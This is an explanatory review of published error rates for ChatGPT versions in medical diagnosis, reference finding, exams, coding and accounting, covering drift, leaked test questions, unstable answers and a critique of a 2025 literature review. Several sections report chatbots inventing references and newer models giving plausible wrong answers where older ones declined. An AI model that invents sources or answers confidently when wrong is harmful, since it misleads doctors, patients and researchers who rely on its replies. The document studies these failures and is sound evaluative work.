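GPT-3.5 did better when it could choose from a list of answers. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool for medical learners and clinicians* (Hadi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on 150 case challenges from Medscape, a website for health professionals. The cases had no images and were published after the model's training data ended. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong option in 76 cases, an error rate of 50.7%, compared with 75% for random guessing among the four options.

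The paper's abstract also reports an "overall accuracy of 74%", which is easy to misread as an error rate of 26%. Hadi and colleagues calculated this figure by judging ChatGPT's verdict on each of the four options separately, 600 verdicts in all. When ChatGPT picked the wrong option, it made two mistakes, accepting a false diagnosis and rejecting the true one, but it still earned credit for rejecting the other two options. A program that rejected all four options every time would score 75% on this measure.

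### Children in an Italian emergency department

Del Monte's team used cases much closer to everyday practice. They wrote 80 vignettes from the records of children who came to a hospital emergency department in Turin between 2018 and 2024. Each gave the history, physical examination and vital signs in Italian. The cases included ear infections, pneumonia and appendicitis, along with rare conditions such as malaria and scurvy. Three paediatricians rated 29 of the cases as easy, 31 as difficult and 20 as very difficult.

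In August 2024 the team asked several chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, for one main diagnosis and two alternatives. In July and August, 23 doctors answered the same questions. A correct main diagnosis earned 1 point and a correct alternative earned 0.75. Imprecise answers earned 0.5 or 0.25, and completely wrong answers earned 0.

| Who answered | Points out of 80 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
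| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 9% |
| Paediatric residents in their last year | 64.0 on average | 20% |
| Paediatric emergency physicians | 60.9 on average | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.8 | 29% |
| Emergency medicine residents in their last year | 44.3 on average | 45% |

GPT-4o scored significantly higher than the experienced paediatric emergency physicians, whose median score was 61.9. Its lead over the paediatric residents was not statistically significant. The emergency medicine residents scored low, probably because they mostly treat adults.

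GPT-4o's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Its main diagnosis was completely wrong in 4 of the 80 cases (5%), and it lost 7.5 points, or 9% of the total. The four complete failures account for 4 of those points, so partly correct answers lost the other 3.5. Each partly correct answer lost between 0.25 and 0.75 points, so there were between 5 and 14 of them. Counting every main diagnosis that earned less than full marks as an error gives a rate between 11% and 23%.

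Del Monte and colleagues contrast their result with the 83% error rate in the JAMA Pediatrics study and attribute the difference to progress in the models. Progress is probably part of it, since GPT-4o gave only one completely wrong answer on the 20 hardest cases. But the cases were also different, because Del Monte's team left out injuries and any case that doctors had diagnosed mainly through laboratory tests or scans. They didn't test GPT-3.5, so they cannot separate the effect of the newer model from that of easier cases.

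The two investigators who wrote the vignettes also marked the answers. They gave each case to each chatbot only once, although a second attempt could have listed the diagnoses in a different order. The doctors had only a written description and could not see the child, whose appearance often helps with diagnosis.

*Language Artificial Intelligence Models as Pioneers in Diagnostic Medicine?* compared diagnoses of patients who came to the emergency department of Maimonides Medical Center in New York. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with GPT-3.5 and the senior emergency doctors close behind. The small gap between the two versions suggests that GPT-4's advantage in diagnosis is larger on unusual cases than on typical emergency department cases.

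### Two reviews, two averages

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis published up to June 2024, most of which tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The models' average accuracy was 52.1%, an error rate of 47.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. Expert doctors were 15.8 points more accurate than the models. Non-expert doctors were 0.6 points more accurate, a difference well within the margin of error.

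Takita and colleagues judged 63 of the 83 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because their test sets were small or because nobody knew whether the models had seen the cases in training. At least two studies had only six cases each. Takita and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so studies with certain results may not have been published.

Researchers at the University of Missouri and elsewhere reported a much lower error rate in *Evaluating the Reliability of ChatGPT for Health-Related Questions* (2025). Mean accuracy across 128 studies was 73.4%, an error rate of 26.6%. The review covers patient education and disease management as well as diagnosis, and ChatGPT did relatively well on educational questions.

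The scoring method also raised the average. Many of the studies had experts rate ChatGPT's answers on scales such as 1 to 5, and the reviewers converted these ratings to percentages with the formula

adjusted accuracy = (L − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

where L is the average rating and S_min and S_max are the ends of the scale. They set S_min to 0 even for scales that start at 1. An average of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 therefore became 80%, when the real ends of the scale would give 75%. The worst possible rating became 20%.

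The same review found no significant difference between version 3.5 and version 4 (p = 0.96). This result conflicts with nearly all direct comparisons of the two versions on exams, probably because the review compared them across separate studies with different questions. About a fifth of the studies did not report which version they used.

### Treatment, drugs and laboratory results

*Evaluation of ChatGPT's performance in providing treatment recommendations for pediatric diseases* tested ChatGPT's treatment advice for 104 childhood conditions in English and Chinese. Researchers asked each question ten times and collected 4,160 answers. ChatGPT's error rate was 17.8% overall and 7.0% in English, which implies about 29% in Chinese if half the answers were in that language.

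ChatGPT's mistakes tended to involve medications, surgery and the definitions of diseases, while its general treatment advice was somewhat more reliable. In early 2023, Rao's team had similarly found GPT-3.5 naming the right drug but giving the wrong dose. The overall error rate of 17.8% may therefore be too low an estimate for questions about which drug to prescribe and at what dose.

The paper gives a margin of error of 1.2 points on the overall figure, which would be right for 4,160 separate questions. The ten answers to each question are not independent, however, so the uncertainty about ChatGPT's performance on other childhood diseases is larger.

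Hadi and colleagues read GPT-3.5's explanations for the Medscape cases and found that it struggled to interpret laboratory values and scan reports, and sometimes missed information that was key to the diagnosis. They did not count these mistakes separately, so there is no error rate for laboratory results alone.

### Invented references

Doctors and researchers also ask ChatGPT to find published studies. Lecturers had already caught GPT-3.5 inventing references in early 2023, and a plausible reference to a nonexistent paper can mislead readers who don't look it up.

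Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, measured how often chatbots invented references. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet a set of written criteria. Chelli took the criteria from 11 published reviews about injuries to the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder, and gave them to the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

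| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| References supplied | 139 | 119 | 104 |
| Invented | 55 (39.6%) | 34 (28.6%) | 95 (91.4%) |
| Found in the original review | 13 (9.4%) | 16 (13.4%) | 0 |

The paper reports that the differences between the three models are highly significant (P < .001), but most of that is due to Bard. GPT-4's rate of invented references was 11 points lower than GPT-3.5's, with a margin of error of about 11.5 points, so this test alone doesn't show that GPT-4 invents fewer references.

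Chelli had asked for randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment, but only 39% of GPT-3.5's real references and 49% of GPT-4's were randomized trials. Chelli also tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever reply had more. This may have raised the rates of invented references, if models invent more when asked for more.

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, ran a similar test on newer models. They asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Google's Gemini for references to guidelines on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. They repeated the requests on three consecutive days and checked all 1,947 references by hand.

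ChatGPT-4.1 with web search was the most accurate, at 51%, so 49% of its references contained an error or left something out. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second at 41%. Both chatbots did better with web search than without it. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 57% across ChatGPT's versions and sessions.

ChatGPT's reported error rate for references rose from 28.6% in 2023 to 49% with a newer model and web access because the marking differed. Pastucha and colleagues required every detail to be correct, including the DOI, a code that identifies a publication online, although they accepted references that gave no DOI. Many errors were a single wrong digit in the DOI, and others were extra authors who seemed to come from elsewhere on the same web page. Completely false references made up between 1% and 22% of ChatGPT's answers, depending on the version and the day.

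Applying the strict rule to the 2023 data reverses the comparison. Of GPT-4's 85 real references, 17 had the correct DOI and one had no DOI, so at most 18 of its 119 references could have passed. Its error rate would have been at least 85%, against 49% for ChatGPT-4.1 with web search. The two tests cover different medical fields and requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

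A reader can often still find a paper when its DOI has a wrong digit, but software that follows the DOI will usually reach a different paper.

### HealthBench, which doesn't measure an error rate

OpenAI released a health test, HealthBench, in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write the test's 5,000 realistic health conversations. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good reply should contain, which gave about 48,000 criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

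According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each of the benchmark's criteria, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another.

Subtracting a HealthBench score from 100% does not give an error rate. In an invented example, doctors might award five points for telling a user with chest pain to go to hospital, three for asking about other symptoms and two for using plain language. A reply that earned only the first five points could score 50% without containing a false statement.

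OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 60% at the launch, ahead of Grok at 54% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52%, according to TechRound. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored doctors.

A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. Becker's report *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives GPT-5.4 a score of 48.1, or 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for medical staff. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

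The newer test includes far more of the hardest conversations than the one on which o3 scored 60%, and in about a third of its examples doctors had deliberately tried to make a model fail. The score of 59.0 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models had stopped improving after o3. The 11-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores comes from the product around the model, much as the calculator and web search raised GPT-4's scores on the accounting exams.

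OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) says the company had doctors write replies to typical health conversations. A separate panel of doctors then reviewed 3,500 replies from doctors and models. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users can choose, above both the doctors and OpenAI's older models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* names GPT-4o as one of those older models.

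Automated monitors also look for possible factual problems in real health conversations. According to the same announcement, the share of replies with at least one fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so it's unclear from this figure how often the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week still get a faulty reply.

### What the person using ChatGPT contributes

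In all these tests of diagnosis, researchers wrote out the patient's details for the model. In practice, a patient or a busy doctor has to decide what to type, and that description limits how good the answer can be.

*Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* tested ChatGPT on 30 vignettes from *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, first with only the patient's history and then with all the information. ChatGPT got 7 of the 30 wrong (23%) from the history alone and 2 wrong (7%) with all the information. A person asking from home can usually supply only the history, and may leave out parts of it.

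Newer models have the same trouble early in a case. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases, giving the information in stages as in their 2023 study of GPT-3.5. The team ran the tests throughout 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Xi (2026) reports in *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did poorly at the start, when several conditions were still possible. Patients usually turn to a chatbot at that early stage, before anyone has examined them.

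AlphaGalileo's *Pediatric Investigation Study Finds AI and Clinicians Together Improve Pediatric Diagnosis* reports a March 2026 comparison of four models with 78 paediatric clinicians on 50 real cases. The advanced models were more accurate than the clinicians, especially on rare diseases, but combining the models' and clinicians' answers gave the best results. The release comes from the journal that published the study.

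That result doesn't guarantee that a doctor will use a model's answer well. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities made about twice as many errors as those who worked alone. To test this in medicine, a study would have to measure the decisions doctors make after reading the answer, rather than the model's accuracy.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 replies from a system that comments on clinicians' work in African primary care. The system uses a large language model but is not the ChatGPT interface. Reviewers judged the reasoning about possible diagnoses strong in 83% of the replies and partial in 15%. They found major gaps or misleading information in 1.6%, and two replies were irrelevant.

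The error rate is 1.8% counting only the serious failures and 17% counting the partial answers too. In one good reply, the system noticed signs of anaemia in the blood results of a 25-year-old woman whose clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose. In one of the serious failures, it did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, where the dangerous possibilities include a pregnancy outside the womb.

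## Doubts about the comparisons: changing models, leaked questions and unstable answers

Most comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat each version as one fixed model, but OpenAI kept updating both while researchers were testing them. By mid-2023 some researchers suspected that the published gains depended partly on the date of the test, on questions that were in the training data, or on a first answer that happened to be correct.

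### The same name three months later

Drift is a change in the answers of a model that keeps the same name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured it by giving the March and June 2023 snapshots of both versions the same prompts on eight tasks. These are the error rates on three of the tasks, with the coding task marked in two ways:

| Task | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
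|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | 50.4% | 23.8% | 16.0% | 48.9% |
| Counting happy numbers (500 questions) | 69.4% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered (50 problems) | 78% | 98% | 48% | 90% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 54% | 52% | 48% | 30% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits ends at 1. Thirteen is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

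On the prime number task, GPT-4 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-3.5 in March and twice as many in June, so which model did better depended on when they were tested.

Error rates on the American medical licensing exam changed much less. GPT-4's rose from 13.4% to 17.6% and GPT-3.5's by 0.8 points, so GPT-4's lead shrank by about 3 points. That lead averages roughly 25 points on licensing exams, so a change of this size only slightly affects the comparison between the two models. Individual answers changed more than the error rates did. GPT-4 changed its answer to 12.2% of the questions and GPT-3.5 to 27.9%, correcting some old mistakes and making new ones.

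### Lost ability or changed habits

In June, GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, about the length of "[No]". In March, the instruction had cut GPT-4's error rate on these questions from 40.4% to 16.0%.

The first version of the paper, in July 2023, tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported those figures, and many readers took them as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that "prime" was the right answer to every question. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30, and found that GPT-4 almost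 always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. This suggests that neither version could test for primes and that accuracy fell because the usual guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the table above uses this fairer test. On it, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points instead of 95. Even its 84% in March may owe little to calculation. If GPT-4 still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it got about 70% of the composites right, and about two thirds of the composites in the range used can be identified from the last digit alone, because they are even or end in 5. In one published reply, GPT-4 wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

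The coding result also depended on formatting. In June, GPT-4 added formatting marks around its code despite an instruction to give only the code, and the marks stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, GPT-4's error rate fell from 48% in March to 30% in June. Formatting also affected the scores on questions that required several searches of Wikipedia. GPT-4's exact matches with the correct answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the software around it could not read the format of the March replies.

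Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from how it responds to a given prompt. OpenAI could easily change the responses by further training, and they saw no evidence that GPT-4's ability had declined. This convincingly answers the claim that GPT-4 had lost ability, but it is less useful to someone relying on an error rate, because a student who got a wrong answer in June was no better off if GPT-4 could have given the right one. Drift therefore weakens the claim that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in calculations that depend on step-by-step working, while on medical exams it affects only the size of the improvement.

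OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to a Scientific American passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted.

### Tests without dates

*Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, a 2024 review that pooled 45 studies, found that more than half did not give their test dates, which makes it harder to allow for drift. OpenAI gave both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more recent knowledge on 6 November 2023, so an undated test of GPT-4 could have taken place before or after that change. More than half of the studies also did not report whether they asked each question in a new chat, so earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

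Other measurements from 2023 suggest that drift was usually modest but sometimes large. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. Its score on an emotion-recognition test rose from 24.9 in June to 28.9 in July, then fell back to 25.1 in September. Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts in *ChatLog* as smaller than 5%.

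The problem continued after GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The change was in behaviour rather than exam accuracy, but it creates the same obstacle for anyone repeating an old test. The 2026 paper also notes that none of the earlier drift studies gives the smallest change its method could detect.

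### How leaked questions change a score

Leakage can distort a score even if the model never changes. Suppose a model would get 60% of a 100-question exam right without leakage, but it has memorized the answers to 30 of the questions. It gets those 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, which is 42, so it scores 72%.

The effect on the version gain can go either way:

| Which model remembers the 30 questions | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Apparent gain |
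|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Both | 72% | 86% | 14 points |
| Only the newer one | 60% | 86% | 26 points |

If both versions were trained on the same questions, leakage makes the gain look smaller than it is. It exaggerates the gain only if the newer version memorised more of them. Training data for both GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 mostly ended in September 2021, so equal exposure is plausible, but a larger model may memorise more of its training data.

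### Searching for overlaps

Only OpenAI can search its training data directly. To check for leaked questions in GPT-4's training data, it removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and looked for exact matches. It then recalculated the score without the matched questions. OpenAI found matches for 39% of the questions on the American law school admission test and for none on the bar exam, where GPT-4's percentile is disputed.

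Narayanan and Kapoor called this method superficial in an earlier AI Snake Oil article, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. The search would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers, even though a model could still reuse the solution it had learned. They suggested measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, but admitted that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

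Researchers can also reword a question and see whether the model still answers it correctly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell changed some details of an MBA exam question without making it misleading to a person, and GPT-3.5 got it wrong. A reader of AI Snake Oil reported that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's version correctly every time. This is only one question, but rewording it widened GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

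### Questions newer than the training data

The cleanest test for leaked questions uses ones that were unpublished when the training data ended. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor placed the drop in performance between problems from 5 and 12 September 2021. GPT-4 could also produce a link to an old problem's contest from the problem's title alone, though the round number was off by one.

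Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, repeated the comparison on about 8,100 Codeforces problems with the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and counted how often each problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. On problems from before the cutoff, both versions did better when the problem appeared more often. The odds of passing a test case rose by 4.5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for GPT-3.5 with each step up a logarithmic scale of appearances. On newer problems, the link disappeared for GPT-4 and was too weak to distinguish from chance for GPT-3.5.

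Popularity shouldn't help a model that works out each solution from scratch, so this is good evidence that both versions had memorised something. GPT-4 still did better than GPT-3.5 at every level of difficulty, before and after the cutoff. On Project Euler, a collection of hard mathematical puzzles, neither version solved any of the 70 or so problems published after the cutoff.

Horace He's result of zero out of ten understates how well GPT-4 does on new problems in general. The 50 coding problems that Chen and colleagues used were also new, with no public solutions before December 2022. Once the extra text was removed, GPT-4 solved 52% of them in March and 70% in June, compared with 46% and 48% for GPT-3.5.

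Medicine has a larger test of this sort. Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk (2024), in *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations*, used exams that doctors in Poland sit to qualify as specialists. Candidates took these papers between 2018 and 2020, but the Polish medical chamber first published them in April 2023. Averaging the published scores for four of the specialties gives these error rates:

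| Specialty | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | GPT-4, January 2024 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung diseases (5 exams) | 62.5% | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| Dermatology (5 exams) | 57.2% | 28.3% | 23.2% |
| Allergology (5 exams) | 62.2% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Children's dentistry (4 exams) | 70.4% | 51.5% | 46.7% |

The training data of GPT-3.5 and the June snapshot of GPT-4 ended well before the exams were published, and GPT-4 still scored 19 to 37 points higher. GPT-3.5 failed all 297 exams. The January snapshot of GPT-4 passed 222, but its training data ran to December 2023 and could have included the exams. It did only slightly better than the June snapshot in these four specialties, which suggests that any leakage added little. GPT-4's lead may be larger than it would be in English, since GPT-3.5 often did worse in other languages.

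In engineering, the evidence on new questions covers only GPT-4. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports its scores on an Indian engineering entrance exam, using step-by-step reasoning and a vote over several attempts. GPT-4 earned 33.8% of the points on the 2023 exam and 39.6% on older questions. Some older exams were easier, so leakage explains at most part of the 6-point gap. In economics, Caplan's exam was newly written, but GPT-3.5 was not tested on it.

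These tests support the view that GPT-4 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 on new questions in medicine and programming. Leaked questions make the exact size of the improvement uncertain, especially on exams that had been online for years.

Detecting leakage has become harder since then. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detection methods on models deliberately trained on test questions. It scored each method by the chance that it would rank a leaked question above a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. After the models had further training by trial and error, one method's average fell from 56% to 53% and another's from 51% to 47%, while a third's rose from 53% to 55%. These scores are all too close to 50% for the methods to be much use in checking an exam score.

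New exams remain the better check because the model cannot have seen their questions in training. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón gave GPT-5.2 Spanish specialist entrance exams that were held after its release, and it got at most 19% of the questions wrong.

### The same question three times

Most exam studies include only one attempt at each question. In *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, Funk, Hoch and colleagues (2024) asked each version of ChatGPT the same 450 questions from the AMBOSS question bank three times, in July and August 2023. They opened a new chat for every question and added no instructions.

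The overall scores hardly moved. GPT-3.5 got 57.6%, 57.1% and 58.4% right in the three rounds, and GPT-4 got 86.4%, 85.8% and 84.9%. The answers to individual questions were much less stable:

| Rounds with the right answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 202 questions (44.9%) | 350 questions (77.8%) |
| Two | 52 (11.6%) | 41 (9.1%) |
| One | 69 (15.3%) | 25 (5.6%) |
| None | 127 (28.2%) | 34 (7.6%) |

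GPT-4 answered 66 questions, about one in seven, correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. GPT-3.5 did the same on 121, more than one in four. The totals changed little between rounds because gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Counting each attempt separately, GPT-3.5 got 42.3% wrong and GPT-4 got 14.3% wrong. If a question counts as right only when all three attempts are right, the error rates are 55.1% and 22.2%. If one right attempt is enough, they are 28.2% and 7.6%. GPT-4's error rate is lower by 28, 33 or 21 points, so unstable answers affect the size of the improvement but give no reason to doubt that GPT-4 did better.

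Mistakes also cluster on particular questions. GPT-4 answered 77.8% of the questions correctly all three times, compared with the roughly 63% expected if every attempt were independent. More than half of its 193 wrong answers came from the 34 questions it never got right, so asking again would have exposed fewer than half of its mistakes.

GPT-3.5's 42% error rate is about 15 points below the rates Gilson's team had found with the same question bank. Funk's questions were easier, though, so the difference may not reflect improvement through OpenAI's updates. AMBOSS put 22% of Funk's questions in its easiest category and 4% in its hardest, compared with 14% and 9% for Gilson's Step 1 set.

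Answers vary less when researchers turn down the model's randomness. Chen and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 snapshots the same opinion survey twice at a low randomness setting, and the answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Users can't change this setting in the chat window. Newer models' answers still vary, as the reference checks by Pastucha's team showed.

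### More right answers and more wrong ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in the *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, because a model that declines to answer scores no point but doesn't mislead anyone. They tested ten OpenAI models, from early versions of GPT-3 to two snapshots of GPT-4, and 22 models from other developers. The five sets of questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as reformatting text. They asked each model every question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

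Newer models were right more often, but they also declined to answer much less often and gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that older models would have avoided. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5 and almost vanished with GPT-4. "They are answering almost everything these days", José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature*, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

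An invented test of 100 questions shows how right and wrong answers can rise together:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 65 |
| Declined | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong | 20 | 33 |
| Error rate if declining counts as an error | 50% | 35% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 29% | 34% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all failures | 40% | 94% |

The newer model has higher accuracy and a lower error rate, but it gives 13 more wrong answers. Both changes come from the 28 questions it no longer declines. It gets 15 of them right and 13 wrong.

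This doubt weakens the claim that GPT-4 misled people less often, at least on tests that let a model decline to answer, but not the claim that it was more accurate. Multiple-choice exams leave less room to decline, although the doctors in Kung's study could not classify many of GPT-3.5's replies to open questions. GPT-4 did not always guess, either. In the mechanical engineering test, it usually asked for more information when a table was missing.

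Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. That makes errors harder to anticipate, because people tend to check answers less carefully when the question looks simple. In a second experiment, volunteers judged whether the models' answers were right. They accepted few enough wrong answers to make their checking a real safeguard only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Most of the volunteers were not experts, so an accountant or a doctor might catch more mistakes in their own field.

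The study did not include models that reason at length or use tools. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same faults in o1-preview and o1-mini, but the examples were hand-picked and so don't establish how common the faults were. In 2025 at least one OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, moved in the opposite direction, declining far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini and giving far fewer wrong answers.

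## The 2025 review that compared the fields

Most researchers tested ChatGPT in a single field. In April 2025, a preprint (a paper posted without journal review) compared published error rates in healthcare, business, economics, engineering and software engineering. Its author concluded that GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 in every field. Other evidence supports that conclusion, but several of the figures used to reach it do not measure the difference between the two versions.

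### How the author collected the figures

The preprint is a multivocal literature review, which combines academic papers with sources such as company reports and news articles. The author gathered error rates published up to early 2025, grouped them by field and drew boxplots, charts of the middle and spread of a set of numbers. These are the headline results:

| Field | Error rate given in the review |
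|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8% to 83% |
| Business and economics | About 50% with GPT-3.5, 15% to 20% with GPT-4 |
| Engineering | 20% to 30% with GPT-4 |

In software, the review reports that ChatGPT succeeded at 87.5% of programming tasks but failed at more than half of complex debugging tasks. Error rates were about 5% to 20% for planning and designing software and 10% to 50% for writing, testing and maintaining it.

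The author acknowledges inferring some of the error rates, because the original studies defined errors in different ways. Where a study did not name the version of ChatGPT, the author inferred it from the publication date or the context. Publication dates are a poor guide to the version, because journals were still publishing tests of GPT-3.5 long after GPT-4 came out. The author also warns that the search may have missed studies and that striking successes and failures are more likely to be published than ordinary results.

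The review gives no count of the studies it includes, so a reader can't tell how many results each boxplot is based on. The reference list has 32 entries, six of them repeats, which leaves 26 works. Some of those are guides to research methods, and many others are about software. Judging by their titles, only eight report results in healthcare, business, economics or engineering, about two for each field.

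The acknowledgement describes the work as a collaboration between the author and "the assistance of ChatGPT". It does not specify which parts ChatGPT helped with.

### Healthcare: two scores from one test

The 83% at the top of the healthcare range is GPT-3.5's error rate on 100 difficult pediatric cases, so it is not evidence about GPT-4. The review's text gives no source for the 8% at the bottom, so a reader can't tell which task or version it describes. Rates that low do occur, as GPT-4 got 6.3% of the Spanish rheumatology questions wrong.

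The review also reports that clinical accuracy rose from 72% with GPT-3.5 to 77% with GPT-4. Those numbers match two scores that Rao and colleagues reported for the same GPT-3.5 model, 71.7% over all questions and 76.9% on final diagnoses. A press text from the researchers' hospital group, republished as *ChatGPT Shows ‘Impressive’ Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, rounds these scores to 72% and 77%. The review's figures could come from another study, but the match is close.

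If these are the scores, the five-point difference is between the overall score and one of its parts, the score for final diagnoses, rather than between versions of ChatGPT. The difference is also small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% range for the final diagnoses, 67.8% to 86.1%, includes 71.7%.

GPT-3.5's accuracy varied much more from case to case. It scored 83.8% on a young man with testicular cancer and 55.9% on a woman whose headaches came from a rare adrenal tumour.

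### Business: a gain that includes a calculator

The review gives accounting error rates of 47% for GPT-3.5 and 15% for GPT-4. Both come from the four professional accounting exams, but only GPT-4 had worked examples and tools such as a calculator. By these figures, GPT-4 made about two thirds fewer errors than GPT-3.5. Without the examples and tools, the reduction was about half as large.

The reference list cites CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, for this result. Its article presents 53.1% and 85.1% as the scores of an earlier and a later version of ChatGPT. The article mentions the calculator only in its last paragraph, where one of the researchers calls it part of the explanation.

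Three years later, *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work from the AI training company Mercor and the finance software company Ramp, still reported the same score without its full context. It attributes the 85.1% to GPT-4 with ten worked examples, but the examples alone raised GPT-4's score only to 76.2%.

*APEX-Accounting* also reports its own results, which are far worse than any of these exam scores. The best model passed 21.5% of the tasks when one success in eight attempts was enough. When all eight attempts had to succeed, the best score was 2.6%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are longer than exam questions and involve working through files, so a low error rate on a certification exam is a weak guide to how a model will do on them.

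### Economics: one figure, outside the range

The review combines business and economics, and reports that error rates fell from about 50% with GPT-3.5 to 15–20% with GPT-4. These figures fit the accounting results much better than the economics ones. The review's only GPT-4 figure for economics is the 27% of points lost on Caplan's midterm, which is above the 15–20% range.

Other economics results fit no better. A single range of error rates for GPT-3.5 would have to run from about 13% to 100% to cover both Landsburg's exam and the college test used by Geerling and colleagues, and it would reflect the choice of exam more than the model.

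### Engineering: a score that needed a better prompt

The review says GPT-4 scored 75% on the environmental engineering exam without help, but Pursnani and colleagues reached that score only with refined prompts. GPT-4's error rate was 33.6% without those prompts, which is above the review's range of 20% to 30%, and 24.6% with them, which is within it. The review's reference list includes a 2024 article on this exam by other authors, but not the paper by Pursnani and colleagues.

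The refined prompt raised the mathematics score by 27 points but lowered the scores in ethics and in water and wastewater. GPT-4 had consistently answered one ethics question correctly without explaining why. When the refined prompt made it explain, it got the question wrong every time. Pursnani and colleagues suspect the model had seen the question before and remembered the answer but could not work it out.

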